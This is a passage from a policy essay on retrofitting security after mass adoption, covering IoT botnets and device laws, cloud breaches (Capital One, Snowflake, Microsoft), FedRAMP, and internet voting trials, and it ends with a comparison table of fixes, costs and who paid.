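Patients had to visit a clinic, where the update took about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Experience with earlier updates suggested that about 0.003% of devices would stop working completely and 0.023% would lose their settings, or about 14 and 107 devices if all 465,000 patients had gone ahead. Because of this small risk, the FDA advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors. It did not recommend removing the devices.

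Reliable totals for the cost of either repair are hard to find. The visits must have made the pacemaker update far more expensive per device than posting a USB stick, and patients and clinics bore some of that cost. But both manufacturers could identify the products and trace most of their owners, both answered to a safety regulator, and the people at risk were their customers.

A cheap camera has none of these advantages. Its maker may not know who bought it, and the device may have no way to accept an update. Schneier, quoted by the FTC staff, said that chip makers and device manufacturers are busy with their next products and have little reason to maintain old ones. After the Dyn attack, the Chinese company Hangzhou XiongMai, whose webcams Mirai had used, announced a plan to recall some of its devices, according to IoT World Today. Such a recall depends on owners noticing it and returning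 cameras that still appear to work.

Internet providers did better with the routers they managed for their customers. When attackers exploited the router flaw in November 2016, Deutsche Telekom sent out a patch automatically, and its customers had to do little more than restart their routers. Mirai had spread through the same remote management system that delivered the patch, so update mechanisms need protection too. In Colombia, the number of infected devices on Telefónica's network fell by 98.5% between September and February. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators took action, which would mean that internet providers can help secure devices they neither made nor sold.

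### Laws on device security

California was the first American state to pass a law on the security of connected devices. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law, SB 327, in September 2018, and it took effect in January 2020. It requires connected devices to have "reasonable" security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, its manufacturer can comply by giving each unit its own password or by making the buyer choose a new one before first use. Only government lawyers, such as the state's attorney general, can enforce the law.

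Britain's product security regime took effect on 29 April 2024. It bans default passwords that are shared or easy to guess. Manufacturers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, though that period can be short. Importers and retailers have duties too. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

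The United States has had stricter rules for medical devices since March 2023. A company that wants to sell a new connected device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws, and a list of the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them, which gives it the leverage that the Energy Department lost with its smart-grid grants. The rules do little for devices implanted years ago.

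The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost anything with software that connects to a device or network. As adopted in 2024, it required manufacturers to start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting from 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027, when products must have secure defaults. Unlike the British rules, the act also addresses abandoned devices directly, by requiring manufacturers to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

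The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label that lets shoppers recognise a secure product. The Federal Communications Commission adopted its rules in March 2024. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025 after the commission investigated its links with China. Even a successful label would appeal mainly to buyers who care about their own safety, but Mirai mostly harmed people other than the owners of the devices it infected.

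### Have the laws changed products?

The best evidence of change comes from the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group that checks each year whether device manufacturers have published a way for researchers to report flaws. The share that had done so rose from about 10% in 2018 to 27% in 2022. Britain was preparing its law during this period, so manufacturers may have been getting ready for it, but large customers were also asking them to publish a way to report flaws. Having one doesn't show that a manufacturer fixes the flaws researchers report.

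Evidence about the devices themselves is much weaker. The password rules are simple enough that large brands have probably followed them, and a device with its own random password would have resisted the original Mirai. Antonakakis and colleagues called random passwords a first step and predicted that attackers would move on to software flaws.

The Aisuru botnet, which spread largely through flaws in routers, cameras and video recorders, produced an attack of 29.7 terabits a second in 2025, according to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. That is almost 48 times the peak of the attack on Krebs. Cloudflare estimated that the botnet contained between one and four million devices. Updates are meant to fix old devices, but in one episode attackers broke into a router manufacturer's update server and used it to infect devices with their own program.

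Kimwolf, a related botnet, had taken over about two million devices by January 2026, according to the security company Synthient. Many were cheap Android television boxes that had shipped with a developer access feature switched on and no password protecting it. The operators reached them through other devices on the same home networks that were already relaying strangers' traffic. Another botnet, BadBox 2.0, infected more than ten million Android devices. Some of these contained the malicious software before they were sold, so a rule about passwords could not have protected their owners.

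These botnets do not prove that the laws failed. Many of the infected devices are older than the rules, and home connections are much faster than in 2016, so each device can send more traffic. The British rules had been in force for less than two years when Kimwolf appeared, and the main European duties had not begun. But California's law had applied to new devices for five years by 2025, and a large part of Aisuru's traffic came from American homes. At the least, rules that apply only to new products, and mostly to their passwords, have not reduced the danger that infected devices pose to people other than their owners.

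National laws also have limited reach. The Internet Society (2019), a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, pointed out that a country that keeps insecure devices off its own market still faces attacks from devices elsewhere. The television boxes are harder to regulate because many come from obscure brands through online marketplaces. A regulator in London or Sacramento can fine a well-known camera company, but may struggle to find anyone to fine for a box whose brand name disappears within a year.

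## Moving to the cloud

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing, meaning storage and processing power that customers use over the internet. They employ thousands of people to look after their data centres, whereas most homes have nobody to look after a connected camera. A business that moves its data onto these companies' machines no longer has to lock a server room or replace failed disks, but it still has to decide who may read the data.

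### Who secures what

Kundra (2011), then the US government's chief information officer, described three kinds of cloud service in *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy*. With infrastructure as a service, a customer rents computing power and storage and runs its own operating system and programs. With platform as a service, the provider runs the operating system too, and the customer supplies the programs. With software as a service, such as web-based e-mail, the provider runs almost everything and the customer can change only some settings.

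Providers call the resulting split shared responsibility. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, looks after the buildings and the software that divides one machine among several customers, according to its *Shared Responsibility Model*. A customer who rents a server has to update its operating system, secure the programs on it and configure its firewall. *Shared responsibility*, an AWS guide for engineers, calls the company's part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud.

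A cloud customer's small mistake can have large effects. If a clerk leaves a payroll file on the office network readable by everyone, usually only colleagues can open it, because the network still separates it from the outside world. A file in cloud storage can have its own web address, so if an administrator makes it public, anyone who finds or guesses the address can download it, and nothing changes in the office to alert the owner.

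The division is partly reasonable, since Amazon cannot know whether a file is a holiday brochure or a list of patients. But the provider designs the settings and chooses the defaults, which affect how many customers make mistakes. This makes it a gatekeeper, as browser makers are for HTTPS.

### "No stopping the transformation"

In 2005 the business writer Nicholas Carr predicted an "inexorable shift" from companies owning computers to buying computing as a service. Carr's article *The End of Corporate Computing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, compared this to factories shutting down their own generators in the early twentieth century and buying electricity from power stations instead. Ten years later, Carr recalled on the blog Rough Type that many big technology companies had found the idea laughable.

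After Microsoft's chief executive said the company was "all-in" on the cloud, Redmondmag's *'All In' The Cloud* (2010) said there was "no stopping the transformation". The programmer Richard Stallman had already objected to such claims in 2008, saying that they probably came from "a set of businesses campaigning to make it true", according to Searls in *Stallman vs. Clouds*. Businesses were campaigning for the cloud, as Stallman said, but computing did move there, as Carr had predicted.

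In November 2010, Microsoft published an unusually complete version of the argument, *The Economics of the Cloud* (Harms and Yamartino, 2010). Harms and Yamartino compared doubters to the bankers who had called the car a fad. They warned that a company that moved too slowly would fall behind its competitors, and that its computing managers would lose control as staff bought cloud services without asking. They also cited a survey of computing managers in which security and privacy scored almost three times as high as the next concern. They answered that earlier technologies had outgrown such worries and that the cloud probably would too.

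Harms and Yamartino used all three premises of the inevitability argument, namely that the technology would be adopted, that delay would do harm and that problems could be fixed later. Yet they advised managers to sort their applications and move the suitable ones first, rather than move everything at once. They warned that moving too quickly where the cloud was not ready could compromise security. They also expected the cloud to become safer than companies' own servers, and some evidence supports that prediction.

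### Cloud First and FedRAMP

The US government turned the forecast into a policy with deadlines. Kundra (2010), in *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management*, complained that federal data centres had multiplied from 432 in 1998 to 2,094 in 2010. He also wrote that the website for a car scrappage scheme became overloaded within three days because the government could not add computers fast enough. Under the new "Cloud First" policy, agencies had to choose a cloud service for new projects whenever a "secure, reliable, cost-effective" one existed. Each agency also had three months to name three services that "must move". It had to move one within 12 months and the others within 18.

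Security was therefore a condition of the policy, but agencies had no standard way to show that a cloud service met it. Kundra acknowledged that experts saw security as a major barrier to adoption. The 2011 strategy estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in annual technology spending could move to the cloud. In it, Kundra listed risks such as depending on a provider to keep customers' data apart, but he also cautioned that "too many controls can be inefficient and ineffective". That is true of any security programme, but an agency facing a deadline could easily take it as permission to use fewer controls. In July 2012 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported progress in *Information Technology Reform* (2012) but concluded that future cloud projects "should be better planned".

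The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) served as a check on the move to the cloud. *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011) required agencies to use FedRAMP for the cloud services they bought and to write its requirements into their contracts. Under the program, a provider hires an accredited firm to assess its service against a standard list of protections. Government reviewers study the results, and if they approve the service, other agencies can rely on that review instead of repeating it.

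FedRAMP gave the government leverage over providers, but it arrived late. VanRoekel signed the order on 8 December 2011, one day before the deadline for agencies to move their first service, and gave FedRAMP 180 days to begin operating. That period ended in early June 2012, days before the deadline for moving all three services. Existing federal security law still applied to those moves, but services already in use had another two years to meet FedRAMP's requirements.

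Agencies also did not always limit themselves to authorised cloud services. According to GAO, the number of authorisations at 24 large agencies rose from 390 to 926 between June 2017 and July 2019, but 15 of the agencies acknowledged using services without one, including one agency that used 90. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies were still using unauthorised services. Cost estimates for one authorisation ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because nobody had told agencies and providers which costs to count.

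### Approving what agencies already used

ProPublica investigated GCC High, a group of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data that the Justice Department adopted before FedRAMP had approved them. The department did its own review and began using GCC High in 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, they were still reviewing the e-mail service. In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over.

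A second team examined two of the services in 2024, under a new director. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using" it.

Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Its representative, John Bergin, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". Kratos, the assessment firm Microsoft had hired, stands by its recommendation. Several of ProPublica's sources are anonymous, but internal documents support its central point that FedRAMP approved the product largely because it was already widely used. Agencies could use GCC High throughout the review, so each year of delay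 made it harder to refuse. This is the entrenchment Collingridge described, which FedRAMP was supposed to prevent.

The approval matters because other agencies rely on it. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) explains that agencies must presume a FedRAMP assessment is adequate unless they can show a need for more or a serious deficiency. An agency without its own specialists is unlikely to challenge the assessment.

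FedRAMP has since become much faster. GSA (2025), the agency that runs it, says it completed 114 authorisations in fiscal 2025 by July, more than twice the previous year's total. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports that an approval took about five weeks, down from more than a year. FedRAMP credits automation for the change. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme, cut to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, had become little more than a rubber stamp. Automation and less rigorous review would both increase approvals, so the number of approvals doesn't show which explanation is right. In July 2026 FedRAMP added a label to its public list for approved services that are still fixing problems, which at least warns buyers.

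### Storage left open

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets. New buckets have always been private, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, but customers could open them to other AWS accounts or to the whole internet. Some did so by accident. Some customers thought the option for "any authenticated AWS user" covered only their own colleagues, but it covered anyone with an AWS account.

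The consulting firm Accenture left more than 137 gigabytes of data exposed, including 40,000 unencrypted passwords, according to Fortune (2018). Spyfone, which sold surveillance software to parents, exposed photos and other intimate data from thousands of monitored people. Those people bore the risk, although they had not chosen Amazon, Spyfone or the setting that exposed their data. In both cases a researcher found the data. Amazon's customers exposed millions of personal records in this way, but nobody knows how many of the exposures led to crimes, according to TechTarget.

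In November 2017 Amazon put an orange warning label on public buckets and added tools for checking permissions. "Unfortunately, none of this seemed to work," according to TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security*. A year later Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a setting that overrides any permission that would make a bucket public. An administrator could apply it to one bucket or a whole account, but had to know about it and turn it on.

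In April 2023 Amazon turned the block on by default for all new buckets. A customer who wants to publish a file now has to turn off the block and then grant access, so one careless click no longer exposes a file. The change inconvenienced people who publish files deliberately, some of whom had to rewrite programs that created public buckets. This inconvenience probably helps explain why Amazon took more than four years to make the block the default, much as Microsoft had hesitated over the Windows firewall.

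The 2023 default did not change existing buckets, and reliable counts of exposed buckets from before and after it are hard to find, so its effect is uncertain. It should still prevent more accidents than the label did, because it applies even to customers who never look at the settings page.

### Capital One

Capital One, a large American bank, had moved much of its computing to AWS. In 2019 an intruder took the personal details of about 106 million people who had held or applied for its credit cards. Alert Logic, a security company, describes the method as server-side request forgery, in which an outsider tricks a server into sending a request for them.

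A rented AWS server can request information about itself from an internal "metadata service", including temporary credentials for other AWS services. Outsiders cannot reach this service directly, but Capital One had misconfigured a firewall program that handled requests from the internet. The program passed the intruder's request to the metadata service and sent back the reply. With the credentials, the intruder had all the server's permissions, which included reading files in storage. Any program that holds credentials and accepts requests from strangers, including an AI agent, carries a similar risk.

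Amazon said that AWS "functioned as designed". That was accurate, but the metadata service was insecure by design, in the same sense as Modbus, because it gave credentials to anything on the server that requested them. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that its competitors had already protected their customers against this kind of attack. The bank had also made mistakes. If it had followed the principle of least privilege, a firewall's credentials would not have given access to so many customer files.

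Capital One paid most of the costs of the breach. It initially expected to spend $100 million to $150 million on customer notifications, credit monitoring and other expenses. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined the company $80 million, and Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action. The regulator's main complaint was that Capital One had not set up an effective way to assess the risks before moving important systems to the cloud.

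In November 2019, four months after the bank disclosed the theft, Amazon released a safer version of the metadata service. The new version requires a program to make a special request for a temporary token, then attach the token when it asks for credentials. An intruder who has tricked a firewall into forwarding a simple request usually cannot make it do both. However, Amazon left the old version running because many customers' programs depended on it. A server remained vulnerable until its owner turned the old version off, even if the server's programs had switched to the new one.

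Most owners took years to switch to the safer version. Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, found in 2022 that 93% of the AWS servers it examined still accepted requests without a token. By 2024 about a third required one. That year Amazon began making the safer version the default on newly released types of server, almost five years after introducing it. The fix was free, but each customer had to find and update old software before using it, and many had little reason to hurry when nothing appeared broken.

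### Snowflake's customers

Snowflake runs a cloud service in which companies store and analyse data. In spring 2024 thieves logged in to many of its customers' accounts with stolen usernames and passwords. Malicious software had collected these from employees' and contractors' computers, in some cases years earlier, and nobody had changed them since. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated, said that it and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations that might be affected. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T. The thieves took records of calls and texts for nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers.

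A stolen password was enough to get into the accounts because they lacked multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. Snowflake said that nobody had broken into its own systems, and under shared responsibility, customers were supposed to protect their own passwords. But Snowflake had left each user to sign up for multi-factor login and had given administrators no simple setting to require it for everyone.

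Snowflake added that setting in July 2024. In October it made multi-factor login the default for people using new customer accounts, and in December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins by November 2025. The stages gave customers time to change how their automated programs logged in. These programs cannot read a code from a phone, so they needed cryptographic keys or another kind of credential.

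Snowflake moved from an optional protection to a required one much faster than Amazon had. The technology was old and familiar, and Snowflake's largest customers had just been in the news. The delay harmed those companies' own customers. An AT&T subscriber whose call records were stolen had no contract with Snowflake and could not have turned the protection on.

### When the provider fails

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the e-mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. A customer that had configured everything correctly was still vulnerable, because the hackers had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in. They could use the key to forge tokens. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw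 in Microsoft's checks, the forged tokens also gave access to business and government mail.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, reported in April 2024 that a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft had let the hackers succeed. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. It had stopped replacing such keys by hand after doing so caused an outage, and had not automated the process as other large providers had. It also had no alarm for old keys. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and urged the company to put new features aside until it had made substantial improvements.

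The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using detailed activity logs for which it paid extra. Customers on cheaper plans did not have those logs. After the attack, Microsoft agreed to provide more of them at no additional charge. The company never established how the hackers got the key. It published a theory in September 2023, and the board complained that it waited until the following March to correct it, although it had known for months that it lacked the evidence.

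Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it in May 2024, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security over other priorities, much as Gates had in 2002. In its April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 engineers had worked on the initiative full-time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, roughly 20 times as much as went into the 2002 halt. The company had moved the service that signs consumer passes into better-protected machines and automated key replacement. It had nearly finished five of its 28 objectives and reported significant progress on 11 more.

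These are Microsoft's own figures, and they measure effort and completed tasks, not attacks prevented. They show how much work a late repair can take, even for a company that controls all the machines. Part of that work is due to the age of the code. People familiar with Microsoft's technology told ProPublica that its cloud services include code written decades ago, and a former National Security Agency computer scientist contrasted them with Amazon's and Google's, which those companies built from the ground up. Microsoft replied that it has to keep a far wider range of products running for millions of customers while it modernises them.

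### Was the cloud safer?

Supporters of the cloud can fairly respond to these failures by pointing out that many customers were worse at security before they moved. Harms and Yamartino argued that much of the cost of good security is fixed, so a large provider can afford expertise that an ordinary company cannot. They added that most successful attacks exploit systems whose owners have not installed updates, and that a provider can install updates for everyone. Code Red, for example, had spread through systems that had not been updated.

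Two later attacks allow a fairly direct comparison between cloud services and software that customers run themselves. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's e-mail software, and broke into tens of thousands of organisations that ran it on their own servers. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the cloud version. In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Those flaws also affected customers' own servers but not the cloud version. Microsoft made both versions of each product, so the difference cannot be explained by one manufacturer being more careful than another.

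These comparisons cover only two products, and the 2023 theft is a counterexample, because the forged passes worked on Exchange Online but not on an agency's own mail server. But the Exchange and SharePoint attacks hit many more organisations, and small ones had to clean up their servers with little expert help. Young's memo called federal use of commercial cloud services "itself a major cybersecurity benefit" because it frees agencies from maintaining their own equipment. That is probably right for an organisation with no security staff, at least for e-mail and other software that the provider runs almost entirely.

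The security advantage of moving to the cloud is less clear for a large bank that rents servers and writes its own programs. The bank already has specialists, who must learn new settings while still doing most of their old tasks. The advantage also depends on the provider's own security. A key stolen from a provider can endanger thousands of customers at once, including those who followed all of the provider's instructions, whereas an unpatched mail server usually endangers only the organisation that owns it.

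## Internet voting: a rollout that security review stopped

Around 2000, many American officials and consultants described internet voting as inevitable, as they later would the cloud. Internet voting usually means casting a ballot over the internet from a computer that election officials do not control, such as the voter's own. More than 25 years later, nearly all Americans vote on a ballot with a paper record.

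### "When", not "if"

In March 2000, Arizona's Democrats held the first binding American election in which people could vote online from home. That month, San Diego's registrar of voters, Mikel Haas, called online voting "more of a question when it's going to happen than if". *Online voting* (2000), a SignOn San Diego column, repeated his remark and argued that if engineers could secure card payments, they could surely secure elections.

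The research firm Gartner was just as confident. Its analyst Christopher Baum conceded that technical problems might have affected Arizona's result but said that "they can be overcome", according to Caterinicchia (2000), in *Gartner Group*. He thought the biggest obstacles were political. By November Gartner was saying that all 50 states should offer some form of online voting by 2004. A federal election official called that date wishful thinking, according to BetaNews' *All States Should Have Online Voting By 2004* (2000). *Internet Voting Note*, a background briefing written after the 2000 presidential election, reported that many supporters saw internet voting as "natural, or even inevitable" and expected technical solutions to the security problems soon.

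These supporters predicted that internet voting would be adopted and that its problems would be fixed. They had less reason to fear delay, because counties do not compete for voters. Some sceptics also expected adoption. Rob Richie, who ran a voting reform group, said in Nextgov's *Internet voting gains new appeal* (2000) that internet voting would "be there eventually", but that a lot of issues remained. In March 2001 a national panel of researchers and election officials advised against using remote internet voting in public elections until those issues had been addressed, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Experts say internet voting will have to wait* (2001).

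### The Pentagon's SERVE project

Americans abroad had trouble voting by post. The Pentagon's Federal Voting Assistance Program (FVAP) helps soldiers, their families and other citizens overseas to vote. In a review of its own work, FVAP (2015) cited a 2001 finding that almost two-thirds of disqualified absentee ballots had arrived too late. In the 2000 election, 84 people voted through an FVAP online pilot, and in December 2001 Congress ordered a larger one.

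The result was the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE), which cost $22 million. The consulting firm Accenture built it for voters from 50 counties in seven states. They were expected to cast up to 100,000 real votes in 2004, and FVAP hoped eventually to serve all six million eligible people. The Department of Defense's internal report *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment* says that only about 400 people had asked to hear when the system was ready, although the main recruitment drive had not begun.

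A voter could use almost any Windows computer, as Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues explained in *Analyzing Internet voting security* (2004). The browser downloaded an ActiveX control, the kind of program that could do anything the user could, and sent the encrypted ballot to a central server. The server decrypted the ballot, separated it from the voter's name and encrypted it again so that only the voter's local election office could read it.

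FVAP asked ten outside experts, including known critics of electronic voting, to review the system. Four of them, the computer scientists David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and David Wagner, published their own report in January 2004. *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* recommended ending the project immediately.

The reviewers worried most about the voter's computer. Encryption protects a ballot on its way to the server, but a virus can change the vote before the computer encrypts it, while the screen still shows the voter's real choice. SERVE produced no paper record for the voter to check, so officials might never discover the change. Attackers could also flood the server on election day or set up a fake voting site. One person could alter tens of thousands of votes, which would be extremely difficult with paper ballots.

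The four wrote that these weaknesses "cannot be fixed by design changes or bug fixes to SERVE", because the weaknesses came from the basic design of personal computers and the internet. They found the same weaknesses in the many variations they considered. They also praised Accenture's engineers and doubted that another team could do better. If they were right, the Pentagon could not secure SERVE after launch, however much it spent, because the weak parts belonged to other companies and to the voters. As an alternative, they suggested voting at kiosks that would not rely on the internet or on unsecured PC software.

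Supporters had a good argument for a trial. Brookings' *The Past and Future of Internet Voting* (2003) argued that only small, scientific tests of real systems could show who was right. Jefferson and his colleagues replied that a successful attack might leave no trace, so an apparently clean election would prove little, yet people would treat it as proof and expand the system. A trial can show whether more soldiers' ballots arrive in time, but not how much fraud went undetected.

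Other reviewers thought the four had exaggerated. Michael Shamos of Carnegie Mellon University complained in Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004) that their estimates of how likely attacks were were "all just guessing", and pointed out that nobody closed all the banks after the first robbery. The four admitted that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack. But the comparison with banks is weak, because a customer can notice a missing payment and the bank can refund it. Neither the voter nor election officials can check a secret ballot this way once it has been separated from the voter's name.

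The Pentagon at first said it was confident enough to proceed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon Votes 'No' On E-Balloting*. On 30 January, ten days after the report's date, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE for the 2004 election. The memo, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Web Voting Program Scrapped*, cited "the inability to assure legitimacy of votes". The Department of Defense report says Wolfowitz was concerned about the public criticism's effect on confidence in the system, so the publicity probably mattered as well as the technical findings.

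Defense officials cancelled SERVE even though they still expected to use online voting eventually, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon scraps plan for online voting in 2004 elections* (2004). Congress kept its order for a trial but let FVAP wait for technical standards. It then repealed the order in the defense act for fiscal 2015, and the Pentagon stopped work on online voting. Some time after the 2010 election, a panel that included a former FVAP director still called internet voting inevitable, according to Smith's *Election voting on the Internet 'inevitable,' experts say*.

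### The Washington, D.C. trial

In 2010 the District of Columbia planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website in that November's election. It published the program's code, held a mock election and invited anyone to attack it. A University of Michigan team did so and reported the results in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012).

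After a few hours of reading the code, the team found a mistake in how the server handled the names of uploaded ballot files, which let them run their own commands on the server by choosing a suitable name. Within 48 hours of the system's launch, they had almost complete control of the server. They replaced every ballot already cast, changed the software to replace later ones, and worked out how nearly every voter had voted. They also found a 937-page file of letters giving real voters their login details for the coming election.

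The team had made the final page play their university's fight song, but officials took nearly two business days to notice the break-in. The intrusion detection system could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack. The District then abandoned online ballot return for the November election.

This was an ordinary coding error, and the testers noted that an up-to-date version of a standard component would have avoided it. The error therefore doesn't prove the SERVE reviewers' claim that the underlying problem could not be fixed, but the trial does support their warning that officials might not notice an attack. The trial also exposed the mistake before anyone had cast a real vote, so it did far less damage than it would have if discovered afterwards.

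### Paperless voting machines

American officials were much less cautious about computers inside polling places. After the disputed count of Florida's punch-card ballots in 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in 2002. It gave states money to replace old machines and required equipment that disabled voters could use. Many counties bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. Brookings complained that localities were buying new voting technology without field tests. *Internet Voting Note* described computers at polling places as "a key first step in the transition to Net voting".

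Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that these machines shared a weakness with SERVE. A voter could not check that the vote in memory matched the one on the screen. If the software had recorded votes wrongly, a recount would produce the same wrong total.

To retrofit security, most places went back to ballots that voters mark by hand, and others bought ballot-marking devices, which are touchscreens that print the voter's choices on paper. Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts hand-marked ballots at 69%, ballot-marking devices at 27% and paperless machines at 4%. The Institute for Responsive Government says 49 states now audit their results after an election, which may involve counting a sample of ballots by hand. PolitiFact names only Louisiana as still using paperless machines, while Ballotpedia's *Voting machines* also lists some in Indiana.

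Ballots printed by ballot-marking devices protect voters less well if few people read them before handing them in. The devices have spread anyway. They were the main method for about 18% of voters in 2020, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and three states, including Georgia, used them for everyone who voted in person.

Georgia taxpayers paid about $54 million for paperless voting machines in 2002 and about $107 million for a replacement system in 2019. The state would have had to replace ageing machines at some point, so the choice of paperless machines doesn't account for all of the second sum. But requiring a paper record in the first contract would have been much easier than adding one later, and Georgia's voters went without one for more than 15 years.

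### Estonia and Switzerland

Estonia has offered internet voting since 2005, and voters cast about half of the votes in its 2023 parliamentary election online. They use cryptographic keys in their national identity cards to prove who they are and to sign their ballots. A voter under pressure from a relative or employer can vote again later, and only the last vote counts. Since 2013 voters have also been able to use a phone to check that the server received the right vote, so a virus would have to infect both the computer and the phone to change a vote without the check revealing it.

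Estonia's record is the best evidence that a country can run internet voting for many years without a known theft of an election. It does not fully resolve the SERVE reviewers' concern that a successful attack might go undetected. In 2014 a team that included J. Alex Halderman, one of the Washington testers, concluded that a foreign government could alter Estonian votes and recommended stopping. Estonian officials rejected that conclusion and continued. The system would also be hard to copy in the United States. Soldiers had military identity cards with similar keys, but when SERVE ended, FVAP had not worked out how to provide digital identities for civilians overseas.

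In 2019 the Swiss postal service published the code of its internet voting system and invited experts to test it. Researchers found that someone in control of the system could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was correct. The government dropped its plan to make internet voting permanent, and the postal service withdrew the system. In 2023 three cantons resumed limited trials with a redesigned version. Voters receive printed codes by post and compare them with codes on the screen to detect whether their computer has changed their vote.

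The Estonian and Swiss checks weaken the claim that engineers can do nothing about an infected home computer. But they came from years of design work and from public testing, and the Swiss version still depends on the post, a dependence SERVE was meant to remove.

### What made refusal possible

SERVE had one buyer, so a single memo could stop it. Paperless voting machines had many buyers, because the United States has more than 13,000 voting districts, and critics had to persuade states and counties separately. But a single buyer is not always cautious, and Estonia's government, which also made the decision nationally, chose to go ahead with internet voting.

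The reviewers also reported before anyone depended on SERVE. Cancelling it wasted most of $22 million but did not take a working service away from anyone. FedRAMP, the US government's security check on cloud services, had a much harder choice with Microsoft's GCC High, which agencies were already using.

Overseas voters could still vote by post, and in 2009 Congress made that easier by requiring states to offer blank ballots electronically and to send requested ballots at least 45 days before a federal election. Voters could then print the ballot, mark it and post it back. In 2010 the military postal service took an average of 5.2 days to deliver completed ballots after accepting them. These arrangements removed much of the delay without relying on the voter's computer to record the vote. They were less help to people without a printer or a reliable post office, who bore much of the burden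 of refusing internet voting.

Some states have allowed internet voting despite that refusal. Wolchok and colleagues reported that 19 states were using some form of it in 2010. Around 30 states now let some military or overseas voters return ballots by e-mail, fax or website. Ordinary e-mail gives a ballot less protection than SERVE, the system the Pentagon rejected, would have.

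## Which fixes worked, and what they cost

The Pentagon could cancel its internet voting system, SERVE, because nobody depended on it yet. In most of the other cases, people were already using the technology when someone set out to protect it. The table compares these fixes and includes SERVE for contrast. A fix counts as effective if it protects most users without any effort from them. The starting dates are approximate dates for when each technology came into mass use.

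| Weakness | Years from mass use to effective fix | Who had to act | Present coverage | Known cost of the fix | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows: unneeded services on, firewall off | 8 or 9 (1995 to 2003–04) | Microsoft | Safer defaults since 2003–04 | More than $100 million for the 2002 halt | Microsoft |
| Web: pages sent as readable text | 20 to 25 | Site owners, certificate authorities, browser makers | 95–99% of page visits in Chrome | About $3 million a year for Let's Encrypt in 2018; site owners' work unknown | Corporate sponsors, site owners |
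| Domain names: forged addresses | Unfinished after about 30 | Domain owners, registries, resolver operators | About 1% of lookups checked in 2024 | Unknown | Domain owners, network operators |
| Internet routes: false announcements | Unfinished after about 30 | Address holders, network operators | 60% of routes matched a signed record in early 2026 | Unknown | Address holders, network operators |
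| Industrial controllers: commands accepted from anyone | Unfinished after about 40 | Manufacturers, plant owners | No reliable figure | Unknown | Plant owners, and the public through bills and taxes |
| Home cameras and recorders: shared passwords | Unfinished after more than 10 | Manufacturers | New products where a law applies, such as Britain and California | Unknown | Manufacturers |
| Amazon storage: files made public by accident | At least 5 (2017 to 2023) | Amazon | All new buckets | Unknown | Amazon, and customers who had to rewrite programs |
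| Amazon servers: credentials given to any program that asked | Unfinished; 5 from first fix to partial default | Amazon and each customer | About a third of servers in 2024 | Unknown | Mostly customers, in labour |
| Voting machines: no paper record | More than 15 in Georgia | States and counties | Paperless machines down to 4% | About $107 million in Georgia | Taxpayers |
| SERVE: infected home computers | Cancelled before use | The Pentagon | Not applicable | Most of $22 million | Taxpayers |

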